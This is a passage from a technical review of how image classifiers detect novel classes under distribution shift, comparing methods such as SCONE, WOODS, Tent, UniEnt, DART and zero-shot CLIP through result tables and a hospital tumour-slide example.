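then |f| is greater than D on every source image, and moving to the shifted image cannot change the sign of f. The classifier therefore gives both images the same label. With D = 2, for example, η must be below −1.69. The result also states that the detector accepts every shifted image, but in this two-class model that is true of any image at all. The energy can never exceed −log 2, so the detector would accept every novel image as well. The proof supports SCONE's gain in classification and says nothing about its ability to find new classes.

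In practice, the margin makes detection worse. When house numbers were the novel class, the fraction of novel images accepted as known (FPR95) was 2.1% with no margin, 10.9% with η = −10 and 19.2% with η = −50. Accuracy on noisy images hardly changed between the last two settings, so too strong a margin worsens detection with little or no gain in accuracy.

Raising the proportion of noisy images in the unlabelled batch helped SCONE but harmed WOODS. As the proportion rose from 0 to 90%, SCONE's accuracy on noisy images increased from 76.5% to 86.2%, while WOODS's fell from 76.4% to 52.8%.

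### SCONE against fixed detectors

In *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization*, Wang and Li (2024) repeated the comparison and added their own method. The table combines results from the two papers. Its accuracy column shows accuracy on noisy images, and for the methods that use the batch, the novel class is house numbers. ViM is a fixed score that combines the features with the logits, and LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

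| Method | Uses the batch | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95, house numbers | FPR95, LSUN | FPR95, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | 75.1% | 48.5% | 30.8% | 59.3% |
| Mahalanobis | No | 75.1% | 12.9% | 39.2% | 15.0% |
| ViM | No | 75.1% | 22.0% | 5.9% | 29.4% |
| WOODS | Yes | 52.8% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 39.1% |
| SCONE | Yes | 84.7% | 10.9% | 10.2% | 37.2% |
| Wang and Li's method | Yes | 86.6% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 12.1% |

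SCONE did better than the fixed detectors on house numbers, but ViM did better than SCONE on LSUN, and both Mahalanobis and ViM did better on textures. Averaged over the three collections, SCONE and ViM are level at about 19%, so these results only partly support Bai and colleagues' claim that SCONE outperforms competitive fixed detectors. SCONE's main advantage is its accuracy on noisy images, which is about ten points higher than that of the fixed detectors.

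These FPR95 figures also leave out the error that matters most under shift, which is flagging noisy photographs of known classes as novel. The threshold accepts 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and the measure then counts errors only on novel images. WOODS could therefore flag most of the noisy photographs and still have an FPR95 of 2%. The AUROC and AUPRC that Chaudhari and colleagues report do include shifted known inputs, so the two sets of detection results aren't comparable.

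Wang and Li use a graph that links altered copies of the same image, and also links source images with the same label. Training gives linked images similar features, and the novelty score is the distance to nearby source images. This method's FPR95 was on average 8.3 points lower than SCONE's over five novel collections. Its accuracy on ordinary images was slightly lower, at 93.1% against SCONE's 94.7% in the test with house numbers.

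One analysis uses a small example with sketches of angels and tigers as the source, paintings of both as the shifted images, and pandas as the novel class. The classifier labels all the paintings correctly if images of the same class in different styles are linked more than 8/9 as strongly as images of different classes in the same style. If the link is weaker, painted angels and painted tigers receive identical features, so the classifier cannot tell them apart. Unlabelled data therefore help in this example only if the network already links images by class nearly as strongly as by style.

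### Later work

Bai and colleagues, like Wang and Li, took the novel images in the unlabelled batch and in the test from the same collection. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested WOODS under a harder condition. The known classes were healthy apple leaves and four leaf diseases, with no shift, and about half of the unlabelled batch consisted of unrelated photographs. The test used cars, textures and flowers, none of which were in the batch.

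| Method | Outliers seen in training | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | None | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| WOODS | Unmarked, within the batch | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Outlier Exposure | Marked as outliers | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Marked as outliers | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

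WOODS did little better than a classifier that had a separate output for each class and had seen no outliers. On flowers it did slightly worse. Shah also found training by constrained optimisation unstable on a dataset of this size. As with SAL, much of the advantage seems to depend on having the new class in the batch. The two methods that learned from marked outliers did better on all three collections, although they had not seen the test classes either.

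Other work questions SCONE's aim of accepting every shifted image of a known class. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that shifts range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make an image unusable, and that a system should reject inputs on which its predictions are unreliable. On this view, a system should flag a tumour slide that is too blurred to read, even if the tumour is a known type. SCONE's training does not distinguish such a slide from one with a slightly different stain.

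Some researchers who worked on SCONE have since added a small amount of human labelling. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses a gradient-based score to choose informative images from the unlabelled mixture, has people label them, and trains both the classifier and the detector on those labels. AHA, another 2024 method, collects labels where shifted and novel inputs are hardest to tell apart. *Temp-SCONE* (Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites it as outperforming SCONE. Labels show which of two unfamiliar groups is the new class, which unlabelled data cannot do.

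Naiknaware and colleagues tested SCONE on data that change over time. They trained it on one period after another, using photographs from ten periods and school portraits spanning a century, and its performance deteriorated as the data changed. Their own version adds a penalty for sudden changes in the network's confidence from one period to the next. The penalty improved accuracy on noisy images when the data changed gradually, but its effect on detection was mixed for one of the two networks. When the data switched abruptly between four image collections, the penalty made no difference, and both methods accepted far more novel images after the first switch.

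The penalty also requires information that a hospital would not have. It measures confidence on shifted images of known classes separately from confidence on images of novel classes, so somebody must already have sorted the unlabelled data into those two groups. Training also uses newly labelled images of the known classes in every period.

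## Does updating on the live stream of inputs help or harm novel-class detection?

Test-time adaptation updates the model on each unlabelled batch it classifies, so it doesn't need the fresh labels that Naiknaware and colleagues needed in every period. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) describes the problem as one where the model no longer has the source data and both known and novel inputs may change during the stream. Whether updating helps detection depends largely on what the update changes. Making the classifier more confident often makes novel inputs harder to detect. Updating only the detection rule can work much better, but only if the stream contains enough novel inputs of a suitable kind.

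### Tent and the cost of confidence

Most methods in this field build on Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced for streams that contain only known classes. Tent changes nothing but the network's normalisation layers, which keep features within a steady range. Such a layer turns a feature z into

z′ = γ · (z − μ) / σ + β

Normally μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the source data. Tent recomputes them from each target batch. If a darker stain lowers a feature on every slide, subtracting the new mean removes much of the change. Tent then adjusts γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the network's weights, with one gradient step that lowers the average entropy of the predictions:

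H = −Σ_c p_c · log p_c

Lower entropy means more confidence. For example, class probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 have an entropy of 1.03, while 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39. The update step comes after the batch's predictions, so it affects only later batches.

Tent relies on the fact that confident predictions on corrupted images are more often right. For a single image, the network could reach zero entropy by giving all the probability to the class it already ranked highest, but all the images in a batch share γ and β, so any change has to suit many of them at once. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, recomputing μ and σ alone cut the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and the full method cut it to 14.3%. Tent can also fail when there is no novel class. When a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

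If the batch contains a new tumour type, the same step makes the network more confident that the new tumour is one of the old types. The top probability for a slide of the new tumour might rise from 0.50 to 0.90, which lowers the slide's MSP novelty score from 0.50 to 0.10.

*Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the length of the feature vector. Tent leaves the weights of the final layer fixed, so it can raise the network's confidence simply by lengthening the feature vectors. If there are no offsets, doubling the length turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 4, 2 and 0, and the top probability rises from 0.67 to 0.87 although the input fits its class no better. In the paper's experiment, lowering entropy lengthened the feature vectors of both known and novel images. This weakens detection because feature length helps separate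 the two groups in many networks.

Their results also show what each half of Tent contributes. The table gives AUROC on corrupted images. The novel class is corrupted house numbers for the two CIFAR datasets and corrupted ImageNet-O images for the other two. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Known classes | Unadapted | New μ and σ only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
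| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Recomputing the statistics improved detection on all four collections. Lowering the entropy then cancelled most or all of that improvement.

### Filtering the stream

Several methods try to keep novel inputs out of the update. SAR, which was built for unstable streams rather than novel classes, skips inputs with high entropy or gradients that look unreliable. It also steers the network towards a flat region of the entropy loss, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023). SoTTA stores only inputs with confident predictions and trains on those. OSTTA drops an input if the network becomes less confident about it after an update.

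UniEnt updates the model on suspected novel inputs instead of discarding them. It scores how closely each input resembles the known classes, then fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the scores to split the batch into presumed known and presumed novel inputs. It then lowers the entropy of the model's predictions on the presumed known inputs and raises it on the presumed novel ones.

*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) tests all these methods under the same conditions. The main test mixes equal numbers of CIFAR-10 images and house-number images, in batches of 200. Both sets have the same corruption at its highest severity, and the model returns to its original state before each of the 15 corruption types. Accuracy in the table is the share of images from known classes that the model classifies correctly when it rejects nothing.

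| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted source model | 81.7% | 0.779 | 0.684 |
| Tent | 85.3% | 0.700 | 0.637 |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 0.681 | 0.637 |
| OSTTA | 85.1% | 0.745 | 0.675 |
| SAR | 85.5% | 0.809 | 0.733 |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 0.872 | 0.774 |
| Tent with sigmoid outputs | 85.1% | 0.830 | 0.747 |

Every method improved accuracy by three to five points, so accuracy alone would show little difference between them. But Tent, SoTTA and OSTTA were all worse at detecting new classes than the model that never adapted, and SoTTA, which had the highest accuracy, had the lowest AUROC.

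The filters were inaccurate. SoTTA's excluded 68% of the house numbers, OSTTA's 53% and SAR's 9%. UniEnt's sorting did best, at 77%. The house numbers that get past SoTTA's filter are the ones the model already mistakes for a known class with high confidence, and training on them strengthens the mistake. This probably explains SoTTA's low AUROC. SAR's better result is unlikely to come from its filter, which excluded so few house numbers. Its AUROC is about what Zhao and colleagues found for recomputing μ and σ alone, apparently on the same network.

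Even with UniEnt, using the score to reject 90% of the novel images, which were house numbers, lowered accuracy on the known classes by almost 20 points. Li and Shelhamer chose each method's entropy threshold to maximise the average of two rates: the share of known images accepted and classified correctly, and the share of novel images rejected. UniEnt reached 65% on the first and 90% on the second, Tent 70% and 60%, and SoTTA 73% and 44%.

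The sigmoid version of Tent has no filter. Like OVANet's one-vs-all classifiers, its sigmoid outputs give each class a separate probability, so lowering entropy need not push an input towards any class. Li and Shelhamer retrained the last layer on source data to fit the new outputs, which kept accuracy on clean images at 93.9%. Lowering entropy no longer harmed detection in this test, as the sigmoid model's AUROC rose from 0.806 before adapting to 0.830 afterwards.

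### Closer classes, harder shifts and varying shares

Tent did almost no harm when the novel images came from CIFAR-100, which look much like those in CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 0.770, compared with 0.776 for the unadapted model, and its accuracy was higher than in the test with house numbers. UniEnt's lead also shrank, with an AUROC of 0.815. Li and Shelhamer suggest that adapting to similar-looking novel images changes the network in ways that also suit the known ones.

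On ImageNet, none of the methods detected novel classes well. This test drew its novel classes from ImageNet-O, varied their share of each batch, and never reset the model between corruptions. All the methods in the table used ResNet-50.

| Method | Accuracy at 25 / 50 / 75% novel | AUROC at 25 / 50 / 75% novel |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted source model | 18.2 / 18.2 / 18.2% | 0.435 / 0.435 / 0.435 |
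| Tent | 7.2 / 5.6 / 4.0% | 0.452 / 0.427 / 0.392 |
| Tent with sigmoid outputs | 8.3 / 7.0 / 5.8% | 0.450 / 0.452 / 0.451 |
| SoTTA | 4.8 / 3.9 / 2.7% | 0.470 / 0.471 / 0.422 |
| OSTTA | 40.1 / 38.3 / 35.0% | 0.438 / 0.430 / 0.419 |
| SAR | 29.6 / 26.3 / 18.4% | 0.414 / 0.410 / 0.438 |
| UniEnt | 36.7 / 35.5 / 32.4% | 0.472 / 0.501 / 0.536 |

Detection was poor partly because ImageNet-O consists of images that fool a ResNet-50. Tent's accuracy probably collapsed because its errors built up over 15 severe corruptions without a reset. Novel inputs weren't the main cause, since Tent named only 9.6% of the images correctly even with no novel images in the stream. OSTTA and UniEnt avoided the collapse and roughly doubled the unadapted model's accuracy, but their novelty detection stayed close to chance.

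Li and Shelhamer conclude that a larger novel share consistently lowers both accuracy and detection. In their results accuracy did fall consistently, but UniEnt's AUROC rose with the novel share, perhaps because it had more novel images to learn from. They also tested bursts, in which one to three batches of only novel images came between batches of known ones, and report that the methods were much less sensitive to bursts than to mixed batches. When the overall novel share was equal, though, OSTTA and UniEnt were each almost as accurate on one arrangement as on the other. With three quarters of the stream novel, UniEnt scored 32.4% on mixed batches and 32.5% on bursts. Tent's detection was worse on bursts (0.345) than on mixed batches (0.392).

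Li and Shelhamer measured how each update changed the entropy loss during the bursts. On average, the loss fell about five times as much on novel images as on known ones (0.018 against 0.0035), so the model's confidence grew faster on the novel images, where it was less justified. Both figures varied widely from batch to batch.

The ranking of methods also depends on the kind of shift. When the known images were artistic renderings and the novel ones again came from ImageNet-O, SoTTA had the best AUROC (0.780) and UniEnt one of the worst (0.392). Sigmoid outputs raised Tent's AUROC from 0.514 to 0.566 but cut its accuracy from 41.0% to 33.3%. This test didn't include an unadapted model, so we can't tell which methods helped. A hospital that chose UniEnt because it did well with house numbers couldn't be sure it would work on a different scanner.

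### Repairs from 2026

Zhao and colleagues argue that UniEnt's two goals conflict whenever it sorts an input wrongly, because it then raises entropy on an input from a known class or lowers it on one from a novel class. They found that even the best entropy threshold for each dataset, chosen using the true labels, sorted only 76% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, 70% on CIFAR-100, 60% on Tiny ImageNet and 67% on ImageNet.

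ROSETTA replaces UniEnt's entropy-raising step with two others. For inputs presumed known, it reduces the angle between the feature vector and the average vector of the predicted class, which raises confidence without lengthening the vector. For inputs presumed novel, it shortens the feature vector. Added to Tent on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the novel class, ROSETTA had an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.923 for UniEnt, and both had an accuracy of 84.3%. Shortening the vectors raised AUROC from 0.856 to 0.938 but still lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 84.3%, since known images mistaken for novel ones also get shorter vectors.

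Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026) reran both methods in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, and ROSETTA's lead over UniEnt did not hold up on CIFAR-10. With the same type of network and batches of 100, UniEnt had an AUROC of 0.922 and ROSETTA 0.851. ROSETTA stayed ahead on Tiny ImageNet with ResNet-50, at 0.656 against 0.618. Hu and colleagues never reset the model between corruptions, and in that setting Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.1%, below the unadapted model's 81.7%.

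Their own method, UAPA, tries to sort the batch better by combining two scores:

S = λ · S_proto + (1 − λ) · S_unc

S_proto is one minus the highest cosine similarity between the input's features and any class's weight vector. These features come from a frozen copy of the source model, so faulty updates cannot distort them. S_unc is high when the adapting model's logits are low across all classes. UAPA treats an input as novel if its S is above a threshold, and raises the entropy of the model's prediction for it. UAPA also keeps a running average of the features of each known class. It pulls the features of presumed known inputs towards their class's average and pushes those of presumed novel inputs away from all the averages.

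UAPA reached an AUROC of 0.962 on CIFAR-10 and 0.933 on CIFAR-100, again with house numbers as the novel class. On CIFAR-10 it had the best OSCR of any method tested at every share of novel-class images from 10% to 90%. Its advantage nearly disappeared when the known and novel classes came from the same collection. Its AUROC was 0.643 there, against 0.621 for recomputing μ and σ and 0.468 for the unadapted model. Detection was also poor (0.527) when each batch contained images of only one class, which could happen if a clinic sends its slides sorted by class.

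Another weakness is that UAPA rescales S_unc within each batch, so the most uncertain slide always scores close to 1, even if the batch contains no new tumour. The threshold on S was 0.65 for ResNet-50 and 0.90 for a vision transformer on the same images, and a hospital would have to choose it without labelled novel slides.

*Beyond Domain Alignment* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different failure, in which the model correctly recognises an input as known but assigns it to the wrong known class. Many methods make target features match the source features in mean, spread and similarity to one another. The paper uses a four-class example to show that this does not guarantee correct classification. Suppose the features of the classes are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a corruption reverses every sign. The mean, spread and pairwise similarities stay the same, but the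 classifier gets every image wrong.

Their remedy, ClassReST, corrupts copies of labelled source images before deployment and trains a small network to correct their features until the classifier scores the classes as it did for the clean originals. After deployment, this network stays frozen while another part of the system keeps adapting to the stream. The test paired corrupted ImageNet with six novel collections and changed which corruptions affected which classes over time. ClassReST averaged 61.0% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 54.1% and 0.730 for DOCO, the feature-matching method it builds on, and 38.5% and 0.572 for the unadapted model. When the same corruptions arrived one after another, its lead over DOCO was smaller, at 64.7% against 61.9% in accuracy and 0.820 against 0.809 in AUROC. The approach presumably works best when the developer can imitate the later shift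 in advance, which is easier for blur than for an unknown staining process.

### Updating only the detection rule

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, leave the classifier frozen, so their method, DART, cannot make the model overconfident. It cannot improve accuracy on shifted known classes either. DART tracks two points in feature space, one prototype for all the known inputs together and one for the novel inputs. If d_K and d_N are an input's distances to the known and novel prototypes, its novelty score is

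novelty = d_K / (d_K + d_N)

A slide 3 units from the known prototype and 1 unit from the novel one scores 0.75. DART works as follows:

1. On the first batch, compute each input's maximum softmax probability. Divide the batch in two with Otsu's rule, which picks the cut-off that makes the two groups' scores differ most. The average features of the confident group become the known prototype, and those of the other group the novel prototype.
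2. On each later batch, score the inputs by their distances to the prototypes and divide the batch again with Otsu's rule to get pseudo-labels.
3. Discard inputs unusually far from their own prototype, average the rest of each group, and move each prototype a fifth of the way towards its new average.
4. Every tenth batch, check whether the two prototypes have changed places, and swap them if so.

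DART does this at several layers and averages the scores, because different corruptions disturb different layers. In step 4, called flip correction, it builds a reference known prototype from the inputs with high softmax probability. It swaps the tracked prototypes if the known one is more than twice as far from this reference as the novel one and points in a less similar direction. Without this check, reversed prototypes would keep producing wrong labels that reinforce the reversal. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, flip correction raised the average AUROC from 0.743 to 0.777.

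In the main tests, half the images in each batch were from novel classes, and all the images had the same corruption. On corrupted ImageNet, DART had an average AUROC of 0.891 over five novel collections. The best fixed score, ODIN, had 0.800. ODIN slightly alters each image before measuring the network's confidence. The 9-point gain was uneven across collections. DART scored 0.994 on textures but 0.666 on ImageNet-O, where a fixed score reached 0.652. Scores that rely on stored source statistics did poorly under the corruptions. Mahalanobis at the last layer had an AUROC of 0.262, which means it usually ranked shifted known images as more novel than shifted novel ones.

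DART was not always the best adaptive method. On corrupted CIFAR-100, OODD, which keeps a growing store of presumed novel features, had an AUROC of 0.836 against DART's 0.777. Both beat the best fixed score, which reached 0.684. However, OODD needs about 5 gigabytes of memory on ImageNet, compared with 0.04 megabytes for DART.

### What DART needs from the stream

DART assumes that novel inputs form a coherent group and undergo the same shift as the known ones. Lee and colleagues consider this realistic because a camera sees only one environment at a time. A self-driving car may meet an unfamiliar vehicle in fog, but not a medical scan. DART's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.95 on uncorrupted images when the novel inputs came from two collections. It fell to 0.68 when they came from all five, since one prototype can't represent so many different groups.

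DART can do much worse when the known and novel images do not share the same shift. When the known images had the most severe corruption and the novel ones a milder version, its AUROC fell to between 0.003 and 0.004. It separated the two groups almost perfectly but labelled them the wrong way round. Lee and colleagues suspect that the classifier was less confident on the badly corrupted known images than on the novel ones, so flip correction, which relies on that confidence, did not swap the prototypes. This is the ambiguity in Wald and Saria's proof, and DART has only classifier confidence to indicate which group is new. The same failure could happen at a hospital whose scanner has deteriorated if the slides of a new tumour come from a referring clinic with a good scanner. Lee and colleagues consider such a split unlikely within a shared environment.

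Detection also gets worse when novel classes are rare. With ImageNet as the known data and photographs of plants and animals as the novel data, AUROC was 0.965 when half of each batch was novel, 0.939 at 20% and 0.703 at 10%. Lee and colleagues largely fixed this by starting with five balanced batches and then moving the prototypes more slowly. AUROC was then 0.962 at 10%, 0.953 at 5% and 0.892 at 1%. But five balanced batches of 200, the size used in the main tests, contain 500 novel images. A hospital looking for a tumour it has never recorded does not have that many examples, and could not balance the first batches without knowing which slides were new.

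DART also needs a small balanced set to place its prototypes when it processes inputs one at a time. With 20 images in that set, its AUROC was 0.921 on ImageNet-O but only 0.687 on photographs of places, where it reached 0.963 with full batches.

Even after the balanced start, most flags would be false if the novel class is rare. With a threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs, DART caught 83% of the novel images when they made up 5% of the inputs and 70% when they made up 1%. Among 1,000 slides, that would mean about 42 correct flags and 48 false ones at 5%, and 7 correct and 50 false at 1%. The tests do not include a stream with no novel inputs, which is what most hospitals would have on most days. Otsu's rule would still divide every batch in two, so the novel prototype would drift towards whichever known slides looked least familiar.

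## Do large pretrained models make target data unnecessary?

Updating a network on target data as it arrives is worthwhile only if the network's features change between the source and the target. Broad pretraining should make them change less. CLIP, for example, was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, which show most everyday objects as photographs, drawings and advertisements. If a known class has similar features in both settings, a detector trained only on the source should rarely mistake it for a new class, and adapting to the target would help little.

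Deng and Jia (2023), in *Universal Domain Adaptation from Foundation Models*, cite figures showing that CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-50 both classify 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but CLIP is 6 points more accurate on ImageNet-V2 and 35 points more accurate on sketches.

Pretrained models still lose accuracy on some kinds of shifted data. In *Universal Domain Adaptation for Robust Handling of Distributional Shifts in NLP*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to sort news headlines from 2012 by topic. In relative terms, its accuracy was 8% lower on headlines from 2013 than on those from 2012, and 34% lower on those from 2017.

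### Scene photographs with CLIP features

Chaudhari and colleagues repeated their SUN397 experiments with ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP's image network. They kept its features fixed and trained only a few layers on top. The table shows results first without a shift in the known classes, then with one.

| Method | Uses target data | AUROC | AUPRC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLOR | Yes | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.95 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
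| Domain discriminator | Yes | 1.00 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.87 | 0.99 → 0.93 |
| uPU | Yes | 1.00 → 0.95 | 1.00 → 0.82 | 0.99 → 0.92 |
| PULSE | Yes | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.97 → 0.94 |
| BODA | Yes | 0.88 → 0.84 | 0.24 → 0.38 | 0.93 → 0.72 |
| CAC | No | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.88 → 0.79 | 0.98 → 0.96 |

Under shift, CAC almost matches CoLOR in AUROC and equals it in OSCR, without any target data. Its AUPRC is much lower, at 0.79 against 0.95. Even the small gap in AUROC matters here. If 70 of 1,000 images are novel, an average of about 19 known images rank above a novel one at an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 9 at 0.99.

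With the better features, CoLOR's lead over CAC in AUPRC is 0.16 under shift and 0.11 without it, so most of the lead exists even without a shift, as it did with ResNet-50 features. But the better features cut the lead under shift by more than three quarters, from 0.73 with ResNet-50.

Accuracy on the known classes also had little room to improve. A classifier trained only on the source was 97% accurate on the shifted target, and CoLOR was 98% accurate. CAC also reached 98%, so the extra percentage point need not come from target data. Adaptation could also do harm. BODA was only 75% accurate under shift, compared with 94% without shift.

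### Adaptive methods on other benchmarks

Deng and Jia compared source-only training with three adaptive methods (DANCE, OVANet and UniOT) on four image collections, including Office and VisDA. The target data contained novel classes and lacked some source classes. Their main measure, the universal classification rate (UCR), is the same as OSCR when novel classes are present.

| Network | Source-only, UCR | Best adaptive method, UCR | Source-only, H-score | Best adaptive method, H-score |
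|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50.5% | 58.6% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| DINOv2 | 71.9% | 69.3% | 74.6% | 75.8% |
| CLIP | 76.9% | 79.1% | 77.0% | 83.1% |

DINOv2 is a large network trained on images without captions or labels. Source-only training with DINOv2 features had a higher UCR than all three adaptive methods. Adaptation still added 2 points of UCR and 6 points of H-score when the features came from CLIP. Only the H-score depends on the rejection threshold, so target data may now help more with setting that threshold than with ranking the images.

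These gains depend on keeping the pretrained network frozen. On VisDA, source-only training with a smaller CLIP network had an H-score of 70.3% when the network stayed frozen and 2.2% when training changed all its weights. The low score suggests that training collapsed under the settings used, so it doesn't prove that fine-tuning always fails. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that some fine-tuned CLIP models detected novel inputs less well than the originals, but that additional fine-tuning on ImageNet-12K, which has many more classes than the usual 1,000, helped.

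### Detecting new classes from a list of names

CLIP can also work without source images. It has one network for images and another for text, trained to give matching images and captions similar feature vectors. To classify an image, a developer writes a short sentence for each known class, such as "This is a dog". The predicted class is the one whose sentence has the feature vector closest to the image's. *NegRefine* (2025) defines zero-shot detection as deciding whether an image belongs to a known class using only the class names and CLIP.

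A common score, maximum concept matching, is the MSP score with κ · cos(a, t_c) as the logit for class c. Here a is the image's feature vector, t_c is the vector for the name of class c, and κ is a constant that sets how sharply the probabilities differ.

Suppose the known classes are flowers, fishes and birds, and the image shows a streetcar. If the image's similarities to the three class names are 0.18, 0.17 and 0.17, and κ is 100, the highest probability is 0.58 and the novelty score is 0.42.

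ZOC, the zero-shot method in the comparison by Chaudhari and colleagues, also has a text decoder that proposes more names for each image. Its novelty score is the total probability of the proposed names that aren't on the list. If the decoder proposes "tram" with a similarity of 0.28, that name takes more than 99.9% of the probability, so the image clearly counts as novel.

ZOC's AUROC was 0.82 on SUN397 and 0.95 on CIFAR100, both with and without a shift. ZOC never uses the source data, so a difference between source and target can't affect it. It would still do worse if the target images differed from those CLIP was trained on.

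Despite this stability, ZOC did not detect new scenes well. Its AUPRC on the shifted SUN397 data was 0.23, and it named only 62% of the images from known classes correctly. Broad class names such as "shopping and dining places" may be part of the problem, since few captions use them. On CIFAR100, ZOC's AUPRC under shift ranged from 0.96 for streetcars to 0.32 for butterflies. ZOC used a smaller CLIP network than CAC, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the value of source labels.

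Image-text models can only be given a finite list of class names. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) found that they often assign an unlisted object to a listed class. Thresholds that gave high recall led to very low precision, and vice versa. Simply adding more and more class names made both classification and detection worse.

The NegLabel method adds names more selectively. It chooses "negative labels", words whose meanings are far from those of the known classes, and treats a close match with one of them as a sign that an image belongs to a new class. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how NegLabel randomly divides these words into groups and averages the scores over the groups, so that one accidental match has less influence.

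Zero-shot CLIP did much better on Deng and Jia's benchmarks, where the classes are mostly ordinary objects with ordinary names. The table gives average UCR over the eight settings with novel classes, using CLIP as the network throughout.

| Method | Source images | Target images | Average UCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | Yes | No | 78.0% |
| UniOT | Yes | Yes | 80.4% |
| Zero-shot CLIP | No | No | 84.2% |
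| CLIP distillation | For calibration only | Yes | 86.6% |

Zero-shot CLIP, which used no images from either setting, outperformed a method that trained on images from both. Deng and Jia's own method, CLIP distillation, added 2.4 points by training a new classifier on the target images to reproduce zero-shot CLIP's probabilities.

Distillation uses the source images to correct CLIP's confidence. It treats half the source classes as known and half as novel, then scales the logits to give suitable confidence on both. Without this step, the average H-score over all settings fell from 80.3% to 0.1%, although UCR fell only from 87.3% to 86.3%. The ranking was still good, but the uncorrected probabilities were so evenly spread that the fixed threshold rejected almost everything. A hospital that relied on class names alone could therefore have a useful ranking but no workable way to flag new classes.

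### Using target images without retraining CLIP

Unlabelled target images can help set that alarm threshold. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Retraining*, propose VLM-OpenXpert, which keeps the image-text model frozen and processes the target data as follows:

1. Compute the entropy of each image's class probabilities. High entropy suggests a novel class.
2. Transform the scores to make them less skewed, fit two normal distributions, and place the threshold halfway between their means.
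3. Take the images well above the threshold and find the main directions in which their features vary.
4. Remove part of every image's features along those directions, then recompute the entropy and the threshold.

Step 4 addresses new classes that closely resemble a known one. For example, CLIP placed nearly all the keyboards in the Office-Home images with the known class "computer". Across three image-text models, about half of the new classes clustered around a single known class like this, and the filtering reduced that share to about a quarter.

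The table gives average H-scores on DomainNet, which contains images in six styles, and six further collections. The zero-shot method is maximum concept matching.

| Model | Zero-shot | VLM-OpenXpert |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| SigLIP | 66.4% | 70.5% |
| ALIGN | 62.9% | 64.5% |

The threshold accounts for some of the gain. In a separate test on CLIP without the filtering, the H-score was 66.9% with a threshold at half the maximum score and 76.4% with the fitted threshold. But the theory behind the fitted threshold assumes that known and novel inputs are about equally common. If only 50 of 1,000 slides showed a new tumour, the second normal distribution might instead fit known slides that are difficult for the model.

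Another approach uses the target images to find names for the new classes. In *Training-Free Label Space Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation*, Lee, An and colleagues (2025) first gave zero-shot CLIP the true names of the new classes, and this alone beat earlier adaptation methods. Their method, TLSA, has to find those names itself. It uses a visual question-answering model to identify the object in each target image, taking the majority answer across five wordings of the question. It then removes synonyms of known classes and names that CLIP can't clearly separate from them. For example, if the model answers "Panasonic" for a picture of a monitor, TLSA should not treat that as a new class.

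TLSA raised the average H-score by 7.9 points over existing methods, and training on its own confident predictions added another 1.6. However, TLSA discards names that occur rarely, on the assumption that they are mistakes. This could remove the correct name of a new class that appears in only a few images.

A pretrained model can also be updated continuously at test time. Lafon, Vargas Hakim and colleagues (2025) argue in *CLIPTTA* that lowering entropy suits CLIP badly because CLIP learned by matching images with captions. Their method uses a loss closer to that training and adds another for streams that contain novel classes. Across 75 datasets, it consistently did better than methods that lower entropy.

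Chat models that accept images can classify them from a list of classes, but an answer outside the list is a poor sign that the image shows a new class. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) gave such models a list of ImageNet classes. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave an unlisted answer for 3% to 16% of images, depending on the group of images. For another model, LLaVA-OV, replacing unlisted answers with the nearest listed class raised accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7%, so many of these answers were other names for listed classes. The experiment did not test whether the models could reject new classes after a domain shift, and far stronger models now exist.

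### New to the classifier or new to the pretrained model?

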